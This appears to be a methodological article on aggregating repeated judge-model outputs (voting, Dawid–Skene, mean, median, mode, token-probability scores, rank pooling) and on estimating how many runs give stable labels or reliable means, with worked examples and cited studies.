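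Agreement between runs may be a better guide to whether an answer is right than the model's own estimate. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, sampled a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 128 times on each of 12,032 exam questions and divided the samples into 16 groups of eight. Groups whose samples agreed kept most of their vote, and divided groups passed most of theirs to groups with similar reasoning. This raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. The model's estimates of how likely its answers were to be true separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance.

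That gain is modest for 128 samples, and part of it may come from the baseline, a vote among the 16 groups in which ties counted as wrong. For most labelling projects, an unweighted vote is simpler and loses little. It is also the only option when a provider withholds token probabilities and the model's stated confidence is uninformative.

### Methods that learn how reliable each rater is

In a panel of human annotators, some are usually better than others. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates how good each one is without knowing the correct labels. For every rater *r* it keeps an error table *C*ᵣ, in which *C*ᵣ(*k*, *ℓ*) is the probability that the rater gives label *ℓ* to an item whose true label is *k*. If π(*k*) is the share of items whose true label is *k*, and rater *r* gave the item label *ℓ*ᵣ, then

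*P*(true label is *k*) ∝ π(*k*) · Πᵣ *C*ᵣ(*k*, *ℓ*ᵣ)

The method uses the current error tables to estimate the true labels, then uses those labels to update the tables, and repeats until the labels and tables barely change. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to two different language models and used 400 human labels to set the starting values.

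The Dawid–Skene method helps when raters differ in quality. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives the example of a few experts among many spammers, where the spammers outvote the experts under majority voting but Dawid–Skene identifies the experts.

Runs of one model under one prompt contain no experts or spammers. The third run on one item has nothing in common with the third run on another except its number, so all runs have the same true error table. If *n*(*ℓ*) is the number of runs that gave label *ℓ*, the formula becomes

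*P*(true label is *k*) ∝ π(*k*) · Π *C*(*k*, *ℓ*)^*n*(*ℓ*)

where the product now runs over labels. Only the vote counts matter. With two equally common labels and a model that is usually right and errs equally often in both directions, the result is a majority vote. Any differences that the method finds between runs are chance, and acting on them adds noise.

A shared error table could still be useful in principle. If a judge model often misses hate speech but almost never applies the label wrongly, two votes out of five might be enough to label a text as hate speech. But Dawid–Skene can't estimate these error rates from the runs alone, because it infers the true label from agreement between raters, and repeated runs agree on the model's usual label whether or not it is correct.

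Dawid–Skene also assumes that, given the true label, raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose a model is right on 80% of items and the two labels are equally common. Five matching votes from independent raters with that accuracy would give odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the label. If the model simply repeats its first answer on every item, the other four votes add no information and the odds are 4 to 1, but Dawid–Skene would still put the label's probability close to 1.

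Studies of panels of different models show similar results. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combined the ratings of five models and measured how well the combined ratings correlated with human scores. On all 1,600 summaries in one benchmark, the correlation was 0.555 with Dawid–Skene and 0.521 with a plain average. On samples of 50 summaries, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.529 and 0.526. Dawid–Skene estimates an error table for each rater, which has 25 cells on a five-point scale, and 50 items are too few to estimate them reliably.

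Ahn's own method needs only five numbers per rater on such a scale. Its advantage over the plain average was larger in panels where some models agreed with the rest much more than others did. Repeated runs are the opposite case, because each run agrees with the rest equally well, apart from chance.

Dawid–Skene isn't guaranteed to beat a majority vote, even when the labels come from different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models that tended to make the same mistakes. Dawid–Skene was slightly better than a majority vote on one dataset (89.5% against 88.7%), worse on another (70.7% against 72.0%) and practically equal on the other two.

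*Cost-Aware LLM-Based Online Dataset Annotation* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) describes a simpler scheme that weights each model by how often it has agreed with the combined label so far. With repeated runs of one model, those weights would all drift towards the same value, which again gives an unweighted vote. Learned weights make more sense when the votes come from different models or prompts, because repeated samples alone give a method like Dawid–Skene no differences to learn. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) recommends planning the numbers of models, prompts and repeated samples separately.

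### One label or the whole distribution

A researcher can also keep the share of runs that gave each label instead of choosing one. Text D's reference would then be 60% "harmful" and 40% "not harmful", and there would be no ties to break.

The main argument for a single label is that many uses require one. A website either removes a post or leaves it up. If someone must give one answer, the most frequent label is a sensible choice, and *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proves a version of this for human panels. When the aim is to match individual annotators as often as possible, the best answer for each item is the annotators' majority label. (When the aim is to minimise squared error, it is their mean.)

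Some evidence suggests that voting also brings labels closer to human judgment. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a majority vote across models agreed better with individual human coders than the average single model did, with a Krippendorff's alpha about 0.07 higher. Voting across different models can offset biases specific to one model, which voting across repeated runs of the same model cannot do.

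Keeping the distribution is most justified when an item supports more than one label. *BayesJudge* (2026) points out that classical methods treat every label as a noisy observation of one hidden true label. It argues for separating the sources of disagreement, such as an ambiguous item, an unreliable rater or the order of the answers, instead of averaging them away. For text F, where the rubric may not specify whether quoted extremist speech counts, the 3–2 split is a reason to fix the rubric, and a reference label of "harmful" would hide the problem.

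A single label can also discard information that would improve later results. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that scores computed from a judge model's whole probability distribution over answers usually did better than scores based on its most probable answer.

Voting also changes the totals for a dataset. Suppose a judge model labels each of 100 borderline posts harmful with probability 0.3. One run marks about 30 of them as harmful, a five-run majority vote marks about 16, and a vote over very many runs marks almost none. If all the posts are harmless, voting removes errors. If 30 of them are harmful but the model can't separate them from the rest, a single run gives about the right total, while a vote over many runs misses nearly all of the harmful posts. Someone estimating how common hate speech is should therefore compare the average total over runs with the total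 from voting, and check both against a human-labelled sample.

Researchers who want the distribution to represent human opinion still need several human labels per item to check it against. Camuffo and colleagues consider language models poorly suited to labelling concepts on which experts disagree for good reasons.

Storing the vote counts for each item preserves information that a majority label loses, and anyone can still compute the label from the counts. The AI-CROWD protocol saves the winning label and a column showing how consistent the votes were. With only five runs, the vote shares are rough estimates. A 3–2 split could easily come from an item the model calls harmful 30% of the time or from one it calls harmful 80% of the time.

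## How are numeric and ordinal scores combined?

When a judge model returns numbers, researchers can combine them by taking the mean (the sum of the scores divided by the number of runs), the median (the middle score after sorting) or the mode (the most frequent score, which is the same as the plurality label). A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median that drops the same number of scores from the top and the bottom and averages the rest.

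The table applies these rules to the six fictional texts. The trimmed mean drops one score from each end.

| Text | Sorted scores | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 5 5 5 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3 3 3 3 4 | 3.2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 3 4 4 4 | 3.6 | 3.67 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 2 2 2 2 5 | 2.6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 1 1 5 5 5 | 3.4 | 3.67 | 5 | 5 |

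The rules' results differ most on text F, which has a median of 5 and a mean of 3.4, although no run gave it a 3 or a 4. The median and the mode match on all six texts, but they can differ. For example, the scores 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5 have a median of 3 and a mode of 5.

### What each rule assumes about the scale

The mode requires only that we can tell whether two labels are the same. The median also requires the labels to have an order. The mean requires equal distances between adjacent labels, so that going from 1 to 2 is as large a change as going from 4 to 5.

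Renumbering the scale shows how much the mean depends on this assumption. Suppose an organisation considers extremely harmful texts far worse than all others, and replaces the scores 1 to 5 with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10, which keeps the labels in the same order. Ranked by mean, the texts are D (3.6), F (3.4), C (3.2) and E (2.6) on the original scale, but F (6), D (3.2), E (2.8) and C (2.4) on the new one. Ranked by median, they are F, D, C and E on both scales.

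Researchers often average ordinal scores anyway. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compares the safety of chatbots by having a judge model grade test conversations from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. It converts the grades to a 0–100 scale in equal steps of 25 and takes the mean. Because a high mean can hide severe failures, it also reports the share of conversations with a grade of 0. Over eight conversations, a chatbot that gets a 3 every time has the same mean, 75, as one that gets six 4s and two 0s. The same precaution makes sense for repeated runs. Alongside the mean of 2.6 for text E, a researcher can report that one run in five gave it a 5.

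### The error that each rule minimises

Suppose a researcher wants a single number *c* to stand for an item's scores *x*₁ to *x*ᵣ:

- The mean is the *c* that minimises the squared error, Σ(*x*ᵢ − *c*)².
- The median minimises the absolute error, Σ|*x*ᵢ − *c*|.
- The mode minimises the number of runs whose score differs from *c*.

For text E, choosing the median of 2 gives an absolute error of 3 and a squared error of 9. Choosing the mean of 2.6 raises the absolute error to 4.8 but lowers the squared error to 7.2. The mean is closer to the single 5 because squaring gives that score much more weight.

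The best rule therefore depends on how much worse a large error is than a small one. If being two points off is twice as bad as being one point off, the median fits. If it is four times as bad, the mean fits, and if all wrong scores are equally bad, the mode fits. For the same reason, a study comparing these rules favours the mode if it counts exact matches with human scores, and the mean if it measures squared error.

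### Outliers and split items

One run that is three points too high raises the mean of five runs by 0.6 points but may leave the median unchanged, as it does for text E. Even if two of the five scores are badly wrong, the median stays within the range of the other three. A trimmed mean that drops one score from each end can withstand only one bad score in five. With three runs, this trimmed mean equals the median.

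This resistance to outliers is useful if the 5 came from a misreading, but if it came from the only run in which the model detected a veiled threat, taking the median discards the one correct score.

The median is less stable than the mean when the runs split between distant scores. If one of the runs that gave text F a 5 had given it a 1, the median would have dropped from 5 to 1, but the mean only from 3.4 to 2.6. Suppose the model gives F a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4. Two sets of five runs would then have the same median only 57% of the time. Across such sets, the standard deviation would be 1.9 points for the median and 0.9 for the mean.

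But a steady 3.4 still poorly describes a text that the model rates as harmless in some runs and extremely harmful in others. The trimmed mean doesn't help, since it gives F the same 3.67 as D, a text whose scores never differ by more than a point. For items like F, reporting the split is better than using a more sophisticated average.

*DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of chatbots' legal consultations, uses the median for this kind of split. Three judge models decide whether a chatbot met specific requirements, such as asking about a particular fact. If their scores are 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, which matches no judge's verdict. In a comparison of 168,383 sets of three scores, switching to the mean would have changed the combined score by over 0.05 for more than half of the sets in two of the categories. The comparison doesn't show which rule is more accurate.

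The mean is more useful than the median for finding the average score of a whole dataset. The average of the six texts' means is 3.13, the same as the average of all 30 scores. The average of their medians is 3.33. Medians drop rare scores, so if many texts occasionally get a 5, as E does, a dataset average based on medians will underestimate the average score per run.

### Cut-offs before or after combining

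A researcher can apply the cut-off for "harmful" (a score of 4 or more) to each run and then take a vote, or combine the scores first and apply the cut-off to the result.

| Text | Vote on the cut-off labels | Median, then cut-off | Mean, then cut-off | Rounded mean, then cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Not harmful (1 of 5) | Not harmful (3) | Not harmful (3.2) | Not harmful (3) |
| D | Harmful (3 of 5) | Harmful (4) | Not harmful (3.6) | Harmful (4) |
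| E | Not harmful (1 of 5) | Not harmful (2) | Not harmful (2.6) | Not harmful (3) |
| F | Harmful (3 of 5) | Harmful (5) | Not harmful (3.4) | Not harmful (3) |

For any odd number of runs and any cut-off, comparing the median score to the cut-off always gives the same label as comparing each score to the cut-off and taking a majority vote. For example, the median of five scores is the third highest, so it is at least 4 exactly when three or more of the scores are at least 4.

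The mean gives no such guarantee, and it labels both D and F "not harmful". On a scale from 1 to 5, the mean equals 1 plus the shares of runs that gave at least a 2, at least a 3, at least a 4, and a 5. For D this is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0 = 3.6, and for F it is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.4. A vote at the cut-off of 4 uses only the share of runs that gave at least a 4, which is 0.6 for both D and F, while the mean adds all four shares.

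Rounding the mean to a whole number has the same effect as lowering the cut-off to 3.5, so D is labelled harmful again but F is not. The mode can also disagree with the vote. For the scores 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5, the mode is 5, which is above the cut-off, although three of the five runs scored below it.

Researchers should check a cut-off written for single scores before applying it to means. They can choose a new cut-off by comparing the means with a sample of human labels. If the rubric defines 4 as the point where a text becomes harmful, applying the cut-off to each run or to the median stays closer to that definition.

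### Even numbers of runs, rounding and missing scores

An even number of runs has two middle scores. For 2, 3, 4 and 5, the lower median is 3, the upper median is 4 and the usual median is their average, 3.5. If scores of 4 or more count as "harmful", the lower median gives the label "not harmful" and the upper median gives "harmful". Choosing between them amounts to choosing how to break a tied vote. Rao and Callison-Burch used a panel of four judge models and reported results for both medians so that the tie rule would not favour any judge.

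Another solution is to round the average of the two middle scores. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, code a preference for one answer as 1, a tie as 0 and a preference for the other as −1. In tests with only two runs, they combined a 0 and a 1 into a 1, because this gave better results than keeping the tie. Software differs in how it rounds halves. Python's built-in function rounds them to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4, while many people would expect 3 and 4.

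Researchers also need a rule for replies without a valid score. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) asked for a short explanation followed by a score from 1 to 10. Their program took the last whole number in the reply as the score. If the reply did not end with a number from 1 to 10, the program tried again, up to three attempts in total. This rule would still misread a reply ending with "8/10" as a score of 10.

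A program should never record a missing score as 0. If that happened in one of text B's five runs, text B's mean would fall from 5 to 4. Leaving out the run avoids this, but it leaves four runs, an even number, so the tie rule matters. Similarly, *DLawBench* excludes judges made by the same company as the chatbot under test, and if only two judges remain, it uses the mean of their scores instead of the median.

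Leaving out failed replies can also bias the results if the failures depend on the content. A model that refuses to score the most harmful texts will make a dataset look safer than it is. Lail and Markham found that a content filter refused some requests and that the refusals varied with the prompt, so they recomputed their main results on the 1,710 examples that had scores under every version of the prompt. No accuracy figure changed by more than 0.2 percentage points.

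### Expected scores from token probabilities

If a judge model replies with only a score, one call can be enough to estimate the mean of its label distribution. A program weights each possible score by its token probability:

expected score = Σₖ *k* · *p*(*k*)

For the text with a 70–30 split between 3 and 4, this is 3.3.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) popularized this method in *G-EVAL*. They had noticed that judge models often gave most items the same score, such as 3 out of 5, and returned whole numbers even when asked for decimals. This produced many ties, which token probabilities can break.

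The benefit of weighting scores by probability depended on the model and the measure. Spearman correlation and Kendall's tau both measure how similarly two sets of scores order the same items. When GPT-3.5 rated summaries, weighting raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401. With GPT-4, the correlation rose only from 0.502 to 0.514, and Kendall's tau fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues argue that the many ties in the unweighted scores had inflated the 0.446 figure.

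*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* later favoured the mean more clearly, finding in March 2025 that the mean of the token probabilities consistently did better than the mode. Ties probably explain part of the gap. Two answers with a mode of 4 are tied, but their means are almost never exactly equal. Rounding the mean, or using the median, would bring many of the ties back.

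To calculate an expected score, a program has to find the token where the model gives its score and rescale the probabilities of the possible scores so that they add up to 1. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, give an example with a scale from 1 to 4. The most likely tokens at the scoring position include 4 with probability 0.3 and 3 and 2 with probability 0.1 each, and the rest are formatting symbols. The three scores' probabilities add up to 0.5, so the program divides each by 0.5 and gets 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The expected score is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.4. Any score missing from the list of most likely tokens, such as 1 here, is given probability 0.

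Thelwall and Yang used this method to have GPT-4o-mini rate 96,800 journal articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. They compared the ratings with the average grade experts had given each university department. The expected scores correlated slightly better with these grades than averaged ordinary scores did, and were the best of the methods tested in 24 of 34 fields, which included 98% of the articles.

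They also asked the model to state the probabilities itself, which worked much worse. In the health and life sciences, more than half of its replies gave the same set of percentages (10, 20, 40 and 30), whatever the article. When the model scored those articles normally, over 90% of its scores were 3s, compared with the 40% in that set.

An expected score also varies when the same call is repeated. Five identical calls about one article gave expected scores between 3.08 and 3.18. Two of the replies had exactly the same text, but the probability of a score of 3 was 82% in one and 92% in the other. Repeating the call and averaging the expected scores reduces this variation.

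Researchers can average several probability distributions and then calculate the expected score, or calculate an expected score from each distribution and average those. With equal weights, both methods give the same result, but with more complicated pooling they can give different results. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu and colleagues combine the distributions of different judge models with weights that depend on the item. Across ten combinations of judge and dataset, this raised the mean Spearman correlation by 0.079 over equal-weight pooling on a logarithmic scale. As with learned votes, repeated runs of one model do not differ in ways that such weights could use.

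### When the model reasons first

If the judge model explains itself before it gives a score, the score probabilities from one call apply only to that explanation. One call is still a good approximation if all explanations lead to nearly the same expected score. *G-VEval* (2024), a method for rating image and video captions, reports this for its own experiments with GPT-4o. One call can be far off when explanations lead to different scores. In the earlier example, a fifth of the explanations mention a veiled threat and lead to a 5, while the others lead to a 2. The expected score over all explanations is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6, but a single call would give about 5 or about 2.

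If *r* stands for the line of reasoning, the variance of a score *s* has two parts:

Var(*s*) = Eᵣ[Var(*s* | *r*)] + Varᵣ(E[*s* | *r*])

The first term is the variation that remains once the reasoning is fixed, and the second is the variation between different lines of reasoning. Using token probabilities removes only the first. Dadkhahi and colleagues found that token probabilities helped little with reasoning models, because the rating was nearly certain once the model had finished reasoning. They used the ratings from repeated runs instead.

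A mean over sampled runs includes both sources of variation and needs no token probabilities. As the number of runs grows, it approaches the full expected score. Liu and colleagues used this method in *G-EVAL* because GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time. They sampled 20 scores per item at temperature 1 and used the share of each score as its probability. Two years later, *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) used 20 runs in the same way. The method also works for current models whose token probabilities are unavailable during reasoning.

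The mean of sampled scores depends on the temperature. If a model gives a text a 3 with 70% probability and a 4 with 30% probability at temperature 1, the expected score is 3.3. If the model replies with the score alone, the expected score falls to about 3.16 at temperature 0.5 and to 3 at temperature 0, unless the model's calculations vary numerically between runs.

Lail and Markham tested averaging scores over eight runs on models from 2026. In each of about 1,750 examples, the judge model scored four answers separately from 1 to 10, and it counted as correct only if the best answer alone had the highest mean. They ran GPT-5.4 at temperature 1 with built-in reasoning off. Ties for the top score fell from 20.4% of examples with one run to 4.5% with eight, and accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.5%.

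Part of this improvement may come from the finer scale rather than better judgment. If every tie had been between the correct answer and one other, choosing at random would have settled half of them correctly, and accuracy would have been 81.9% with one run and 83.8% with eight. Those are upper limits, so the real gain from averaging could be larger than 1.9 points. Ties still matter when choosing how to combine runs, because a median would leave more of them than a mean. The median of eight whole numbers is always a whole or half number, while the mean can be any multiple of one eighth.

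### Calibrating the scores with human labels

The mean, median and mode can all be wrong if the judge model uses one of the labels too often or too rarely. For example, when Dadkhahi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash three slightly different versions of a pairwise comparison prompt, the share of ties ranged from 12.4% to 37.6%. A majority vote passes such differences on to the reference labels. It also treats a 5–4 vote the same as a 9–0 vote.

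The method uses a small set of human labels to learn which label a pattern of votes usually corresponds to. For each pair of answers, it calculates how far the votes for one answer exceed those for the other, and how common ties are. A simple statistical model uses these two numbers to estimate the probability that each of the three labels (first answer preferred, second answer preferred, or tie) is correct. The method then chooses the label with the smallest expected absolute error, counting a tie as halfway between the two preferences.

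Suppose the estimated probabilities are 0.45 for answer A, 0.35 for a tie and 0.20 for answer B. The expected errors are:

- A: 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.75
- Tie: 0.45 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.65
- B: 0.35 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.25

The method returns a tie, even though A is the most probable label. It is equivalent to taking the median of the estimated probabilities, because the median minimises absolute error. The method returns a preference only if that preference's probability is more than one half.

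With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12 runs per pair, the method was more accurate than a majority vote on all eight datasets, by 5 to 14 percentage points. On a test of factual accuracy, it was right on 56.6% of the pairs, and the majority vote was right on 42.4%. Two other reasoning models showed the same pattern on the six datasets tested.

The comparison is not entirely even, because the majority vote used no human labels. Dadkhahi and colleagues used about 5% of each dataset for calibration, typically 50 to 100 pairs, and 20 pairs were enough to beat the majority vote on the two datasets they examined most closely. Their comparison over many runs also left out a plain median of the votes, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the human labels and how much from changing the rule. Calibration on one task did not always carry over to another. Calibrating on English–German translations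 usually made the results worse on Chinese–English ones.

Few studies seem to directly compare the mean, median and mode over repeated runs of one judge model. The closest evidence, from token probabilities and from the paraphrased prompts in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, favours the mean over the mode for ranking items correctly. It provides little information about the median, and even less about items whose scores fall at opposite ends of the scale.

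### Combining rankings

Some judge models rank several items in one reply, so each run gives every item a position instead of a score. The Borda count gives an item one point for each item ranked below it and adds the points across runs. This produces the same order as the average rank. Median rank instead orders items by the middle of each item's positions.

Suppose five runs rank four answers. Three runs return P, Q, R, S, and two return Q, R, S, P.

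| Answer | Ranks | Borda points | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 1 1 4 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Q | 2 2 2 1 1 | 12 | 2 |
| R | 3 3 3 2 2 | 7 | 3 |
| S | 4 4 4 3 3 | 2 | 4 |

The Borda count puts Q first because two runs ranked P last. Median rank puts P first because those two runs can't outweigh the other three. As with scores, the better choice depends on whether the two low rankings are mistakes or reflect a real flaw in P.

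The Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the list. Removing the two losing answers, R and S, changes the winner, because P then beats Q by three points to two. Median rank can produce many ties when there are more items and few runs, and researchers often need a second rule, such as average rank, to break them.

An incomplete ranking is harder to repair than a missing score. If a reply omits an item or lists one twice, the positions of the other items may be wrong too, so repeating the call is safer than correcting the ranking.

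Combining rankings can't produce a meaningful order when the items are nearly identical. Zhu and Zhang needed a judge model to order solutions that were almost equally likely to be correct, and they simulated whether more sampling would make the order stable enough for their study. A design with 748,000 calls failed in all 500 simulations.

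## How many runs are enough?

The number of runs needed depends on what has to be stable. A website that removes posts needs each post to get the same label if it is rated again. A teacher who grades essays needs a precise mean score for each essay, while a researcher who reports the average harmfulness of a dataset needs only that average to be precise. The same judge model might need 15 runs per post to produce stable labels but only one run per post to estimate the average.

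### Runs needed for a stable vote

Suppose an item has two possible labels and the judge model returns the modal label with probability *p*. Over an odd number *R* of independent runs, a majority vote returns the modal label with probability

*P* = Σⱼ C(*R*, *j*) · *p*^*j* · (1 − *p*)^(*R* − *j*)

where the sum covers every *j* above *R*/2, and C(*R*, *j*) counts the ways in which exactly *j* of the *R* runs can return the modal label. For three runs this reduces to 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, which is 0.972 when *p* is 0.9.

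| Probability of the modal label | Three-run vote returns it | Five-run vote returns it | Runs needed for 95% | Runs needed for two votes to match 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97.2% | 99.1% | 3 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 89.6% | 94.2% | 7 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 78.4% | 83.7% | 15 | 23 |
| 0.6 | 64.8% | 68.3% | 67 | about 93 |
| 0.55 | 57.5% | 59.3% | about 270 | about 380 |

The requirement climbs steeply as the labels approach an even split. Beyond a handful of runs, the number needed for 95% is roughly

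*R* ≈ 2.7 · *p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − 0.5)²

so halving the distance between *p* and one half takes about four times as many runs. At *p* = 0.51 the vote needs about 6,800.

The last column is stricter because either of the two votes can miss the modal label. With *p* = 0.8, two single runs match 68% of the time, two independent three-run votes 81%, and two five-run votes 89%. This is the column to plan from if another team needs to be able to reproduce the reference labels.

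A researcher can stop a five-run vote once three runs agree, because any remaining runs can't change the label. For an item with *p* = 0.9, this lowers the average to 3.3 calls, but it leaves a less complete record of the vote shares.

Most datasets mix stable and unstable items, so an average over all items can hide poor reliability on the unstable ones. Suppose *p*, the probability that one run returns an item's modal label, is 0.99 for 80% of the items and 0.6 for the rest. One run returns the modal label for 91.2% of the items on average, a three-run vote for 92.9%, and an eleven-run vote for 95.1%. For the unstable items, however, the eleven-run vote returns the modal label only 75% of the time.

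Yagubyan found the same pattern. Each pair of answers had 50 recorded verdicts. Yagubyan repeatedly drew random samples of every size from 1 to 50 and checked whether the majority in each sample matched the majority of all 50.

| Pairs of answers | Trials for 90% agreement | Trials for 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| The 14 most stable | 1 | 3 |
| The other 15 | 15 | more than 50 |

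A single trial matched the 50-trial verdict 86.6% of the time, and using three trials raised that by less than four percentage points.

The smaller samples came from the same 50 trials as the reference verdict, so the curve doesn't show how well a vote would match the verdict from a fresh set of 50. For a pair with *p* = 0.55, even a 50-trial vote returns the modal label only about 76% of the time, yet the curve uses that vote as its fixed reference. The figure of 11 is therefore probably too low for these pairs, but it is probably too high for ordinary data, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality.

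Yagubyan also cites the curve to support running at least ten trials at temperature 0, but the curve comes from trials at temperature 1. Verdicts changed much less often at temperature 0, so fewer trials might be enough there.

### Runs needed for a precise mean

If an item's scores have standard deviation *s* from run to run, the standard error of their mean, which is its typical distance from the long-run average, is

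standard error = *s* / √*R*

Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. In the six fictional texts, the typical noise was 1.1 points, so a five-run mean has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Reducing that to 0.25 would take 19 runs.

In *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity*, Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 2,645 pictures of university lecture boards 50 times each. They chose 50 runs after scoring one picture 5,000 times and comparing the means of increasingly large subsets. The model rated that picture's readability, on a scale from 1 to 10, as 9 in 4,324 runs and 8 in the other 676. The standard deviation is 0.34, so the standard error of the mean is 0.15 with five runs and 0.05 with 50.

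They chose 50 runs because the error curve was nearly flat by then. But a curve that follows 1/√*R* flattens gradually, and further runs never stop helping, so the number of runs should depend on the precision the study needs. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 would take 12 runs for this picture's readability score and 26 for its visual elements score, which varied more.

The test picture's scores also varied less than most. When the team scored pictures from 32 courses 150 times each, the standard deviation of the readability score averaged 4.9% of the mean, compared with 3.9% for the test picture. It was 12.8% for the least stable picture, which would need about 11 times as many runs as the test picture for the same relative precision. A single item is therefore a poor basis for choosing the number of runs for a whole dataset.

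Whether a standard error of 0.1 is small depends on how much the items differ. The Spearman–Brown formula takes this into account. If a single run has reliability ρ, measured as an ICC, the mean of *R* runs has reliability

ρ(*R*) = *R*ρ / (1 + (*R* − 1)ρ)

For the six texts, ρ is 0.557, and five runs give 5 × 0.557 / (1 + 4 × 0.557) = 0.863, the same value as the direct calculation. Solving for *R* gives the number of runs needed for a target reliability ρ*:

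*R* = ρ*(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − ρ*))

The six texts need four runs to reach 0.8, eight to reach 0.9 and 16 to reach 0.95.

Even when reliability is high, the mean scores may not distinguish two similar items. By this formula, three runs would raise the ICC of GPT-4o-mini's scores in Yagubyan's study from 0.58 to 0.80. But the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points on average, while the noise in each score was about 0.6 points. Each answer would need about 80 runs for that gap to be twice its standard error. GPT-4.1-mini, with an average gap of 0.36 points, would need about 23 runs per answer.

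### How error curves can mislead

Researchers often justify a number of runs by showing that smaller samples give results close to those of the full set. Gautam and colleagues did this for their safety scores, which range from 0 to 100. They ran each audit ten times, drew subsets of one to nine runs and measured how far each subset's mean was from the ten-run mean. For ordinary chatbots, the average gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. For versions altered to stop refusing harmful requests, it was under 2 points with three or more runs. They concluded that ten runs bring the scores to within about one point.

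Much of that fall comes from the method itself, because all nine runs in a subset of nine are also among the ten in the reference. The typical gap for a subset of *k* runs is proportional to √(1/*k* − 1/10), which is one-ninth as large at *k* = 9 as at *k* = 1. Dividing the single-run gap of 8.3 by 9 gives 0.92, so almost any set of scores would have produced the same improvement.

The same formula gives a better estimate of the error. If the runs were independent, a ten-run mean would typically be about 2.8 points from the long-run average, and the difference between two such means would typically be about 3.9 points from its true value. The smallest of the 5- to 20-point differences that the study interprets are not much larger than that. Each rerun repeated the whole conversation with the chatbot, so the noise doesn't come only from the judge model.

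*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) identifies the same flaw in its own earlier version. That version used samples drawn from ten answers to report the percentage of precision each extra run added, but those percentages follow from a formula "that holds for any data". The corrected version drops them.

### Planning from a pilot

Żatuchin's replacement is to run about ten repeats on a pilot set, estimate how much of the variance is noise and how much comes from differences between items, and then calculate the number of runs:

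*R* = 4 × (noise variance / item variance) for a reliability of 0.8

For a reliability of 0.9, the multiplier is 9. This rule is another form of the Spearman–Brown formula. For the six texts, the noise variance is 1.183 and the item variance is 1.486, so the rule gives 3.2 runs for a reliability of 0.8 and 7.2 for 0.9. These round up to four and eight runs, as before.

In September 2026 Żatuchin tested such forecasts on three collections of repeated model outputs that other researchers had gathered. The first contained ChatGPT's answers to 62 political questions, asked 100 times under each of five personas. The second contained 24 models' scores on political orientation tests, and the third contained five models' accuracy on benchmark tasks. Thirty-seven of the 39 reliability forecasts were within 0.05 of the measured value, and the other two were partly successful.

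Only ten of the 39 forecasts were for more runs than the pilot had. These used the first ten rounds of the ChatGPT answers to predict the reliability of means over 20 and 50 rounds, and the largest error was 0.038. The other two collections had only ten runs per item, so the forecasts and the measurements used the same runs. None of the data were ratings by a judge model. Żatuchin is also affiliated with a company whose product uses the method. Still, the ten longer forecasts are good evidence that the formula works on repeated model outputs.

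The tests did not support a fixed number of runs. The first version of Żatuchin's paper recommended 5 to 20 runs depending on the purpose, but it based these numbers on synthetic data loaded by mistake. In the real data, which were counts of the brands that models recommended, the number of runs needed varied widely between sets of questions. Across 250 different questions, one run had a reliability of 0.84. Across five versions of a single question about gifts, put to Gemini, five runs reached a reliability of only 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.52. The rule suggested 56 runs for that set, with a lower bound of 19 and no upper bound. The five versions produced such similar counts that the pilot could not establish whether they differed.

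A pilot therefore needs a good number of items, and they should vary as much as the items in the full dataset. A reliability figure can reflect the items more than the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) calculated KR-20, which measures how consistently the elements of a rubric go together, for the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5. The result was 0.5223, compared with 0.5231 for a set of verdicts with no scoring errors, so the coefficient was low because of the answers under review.

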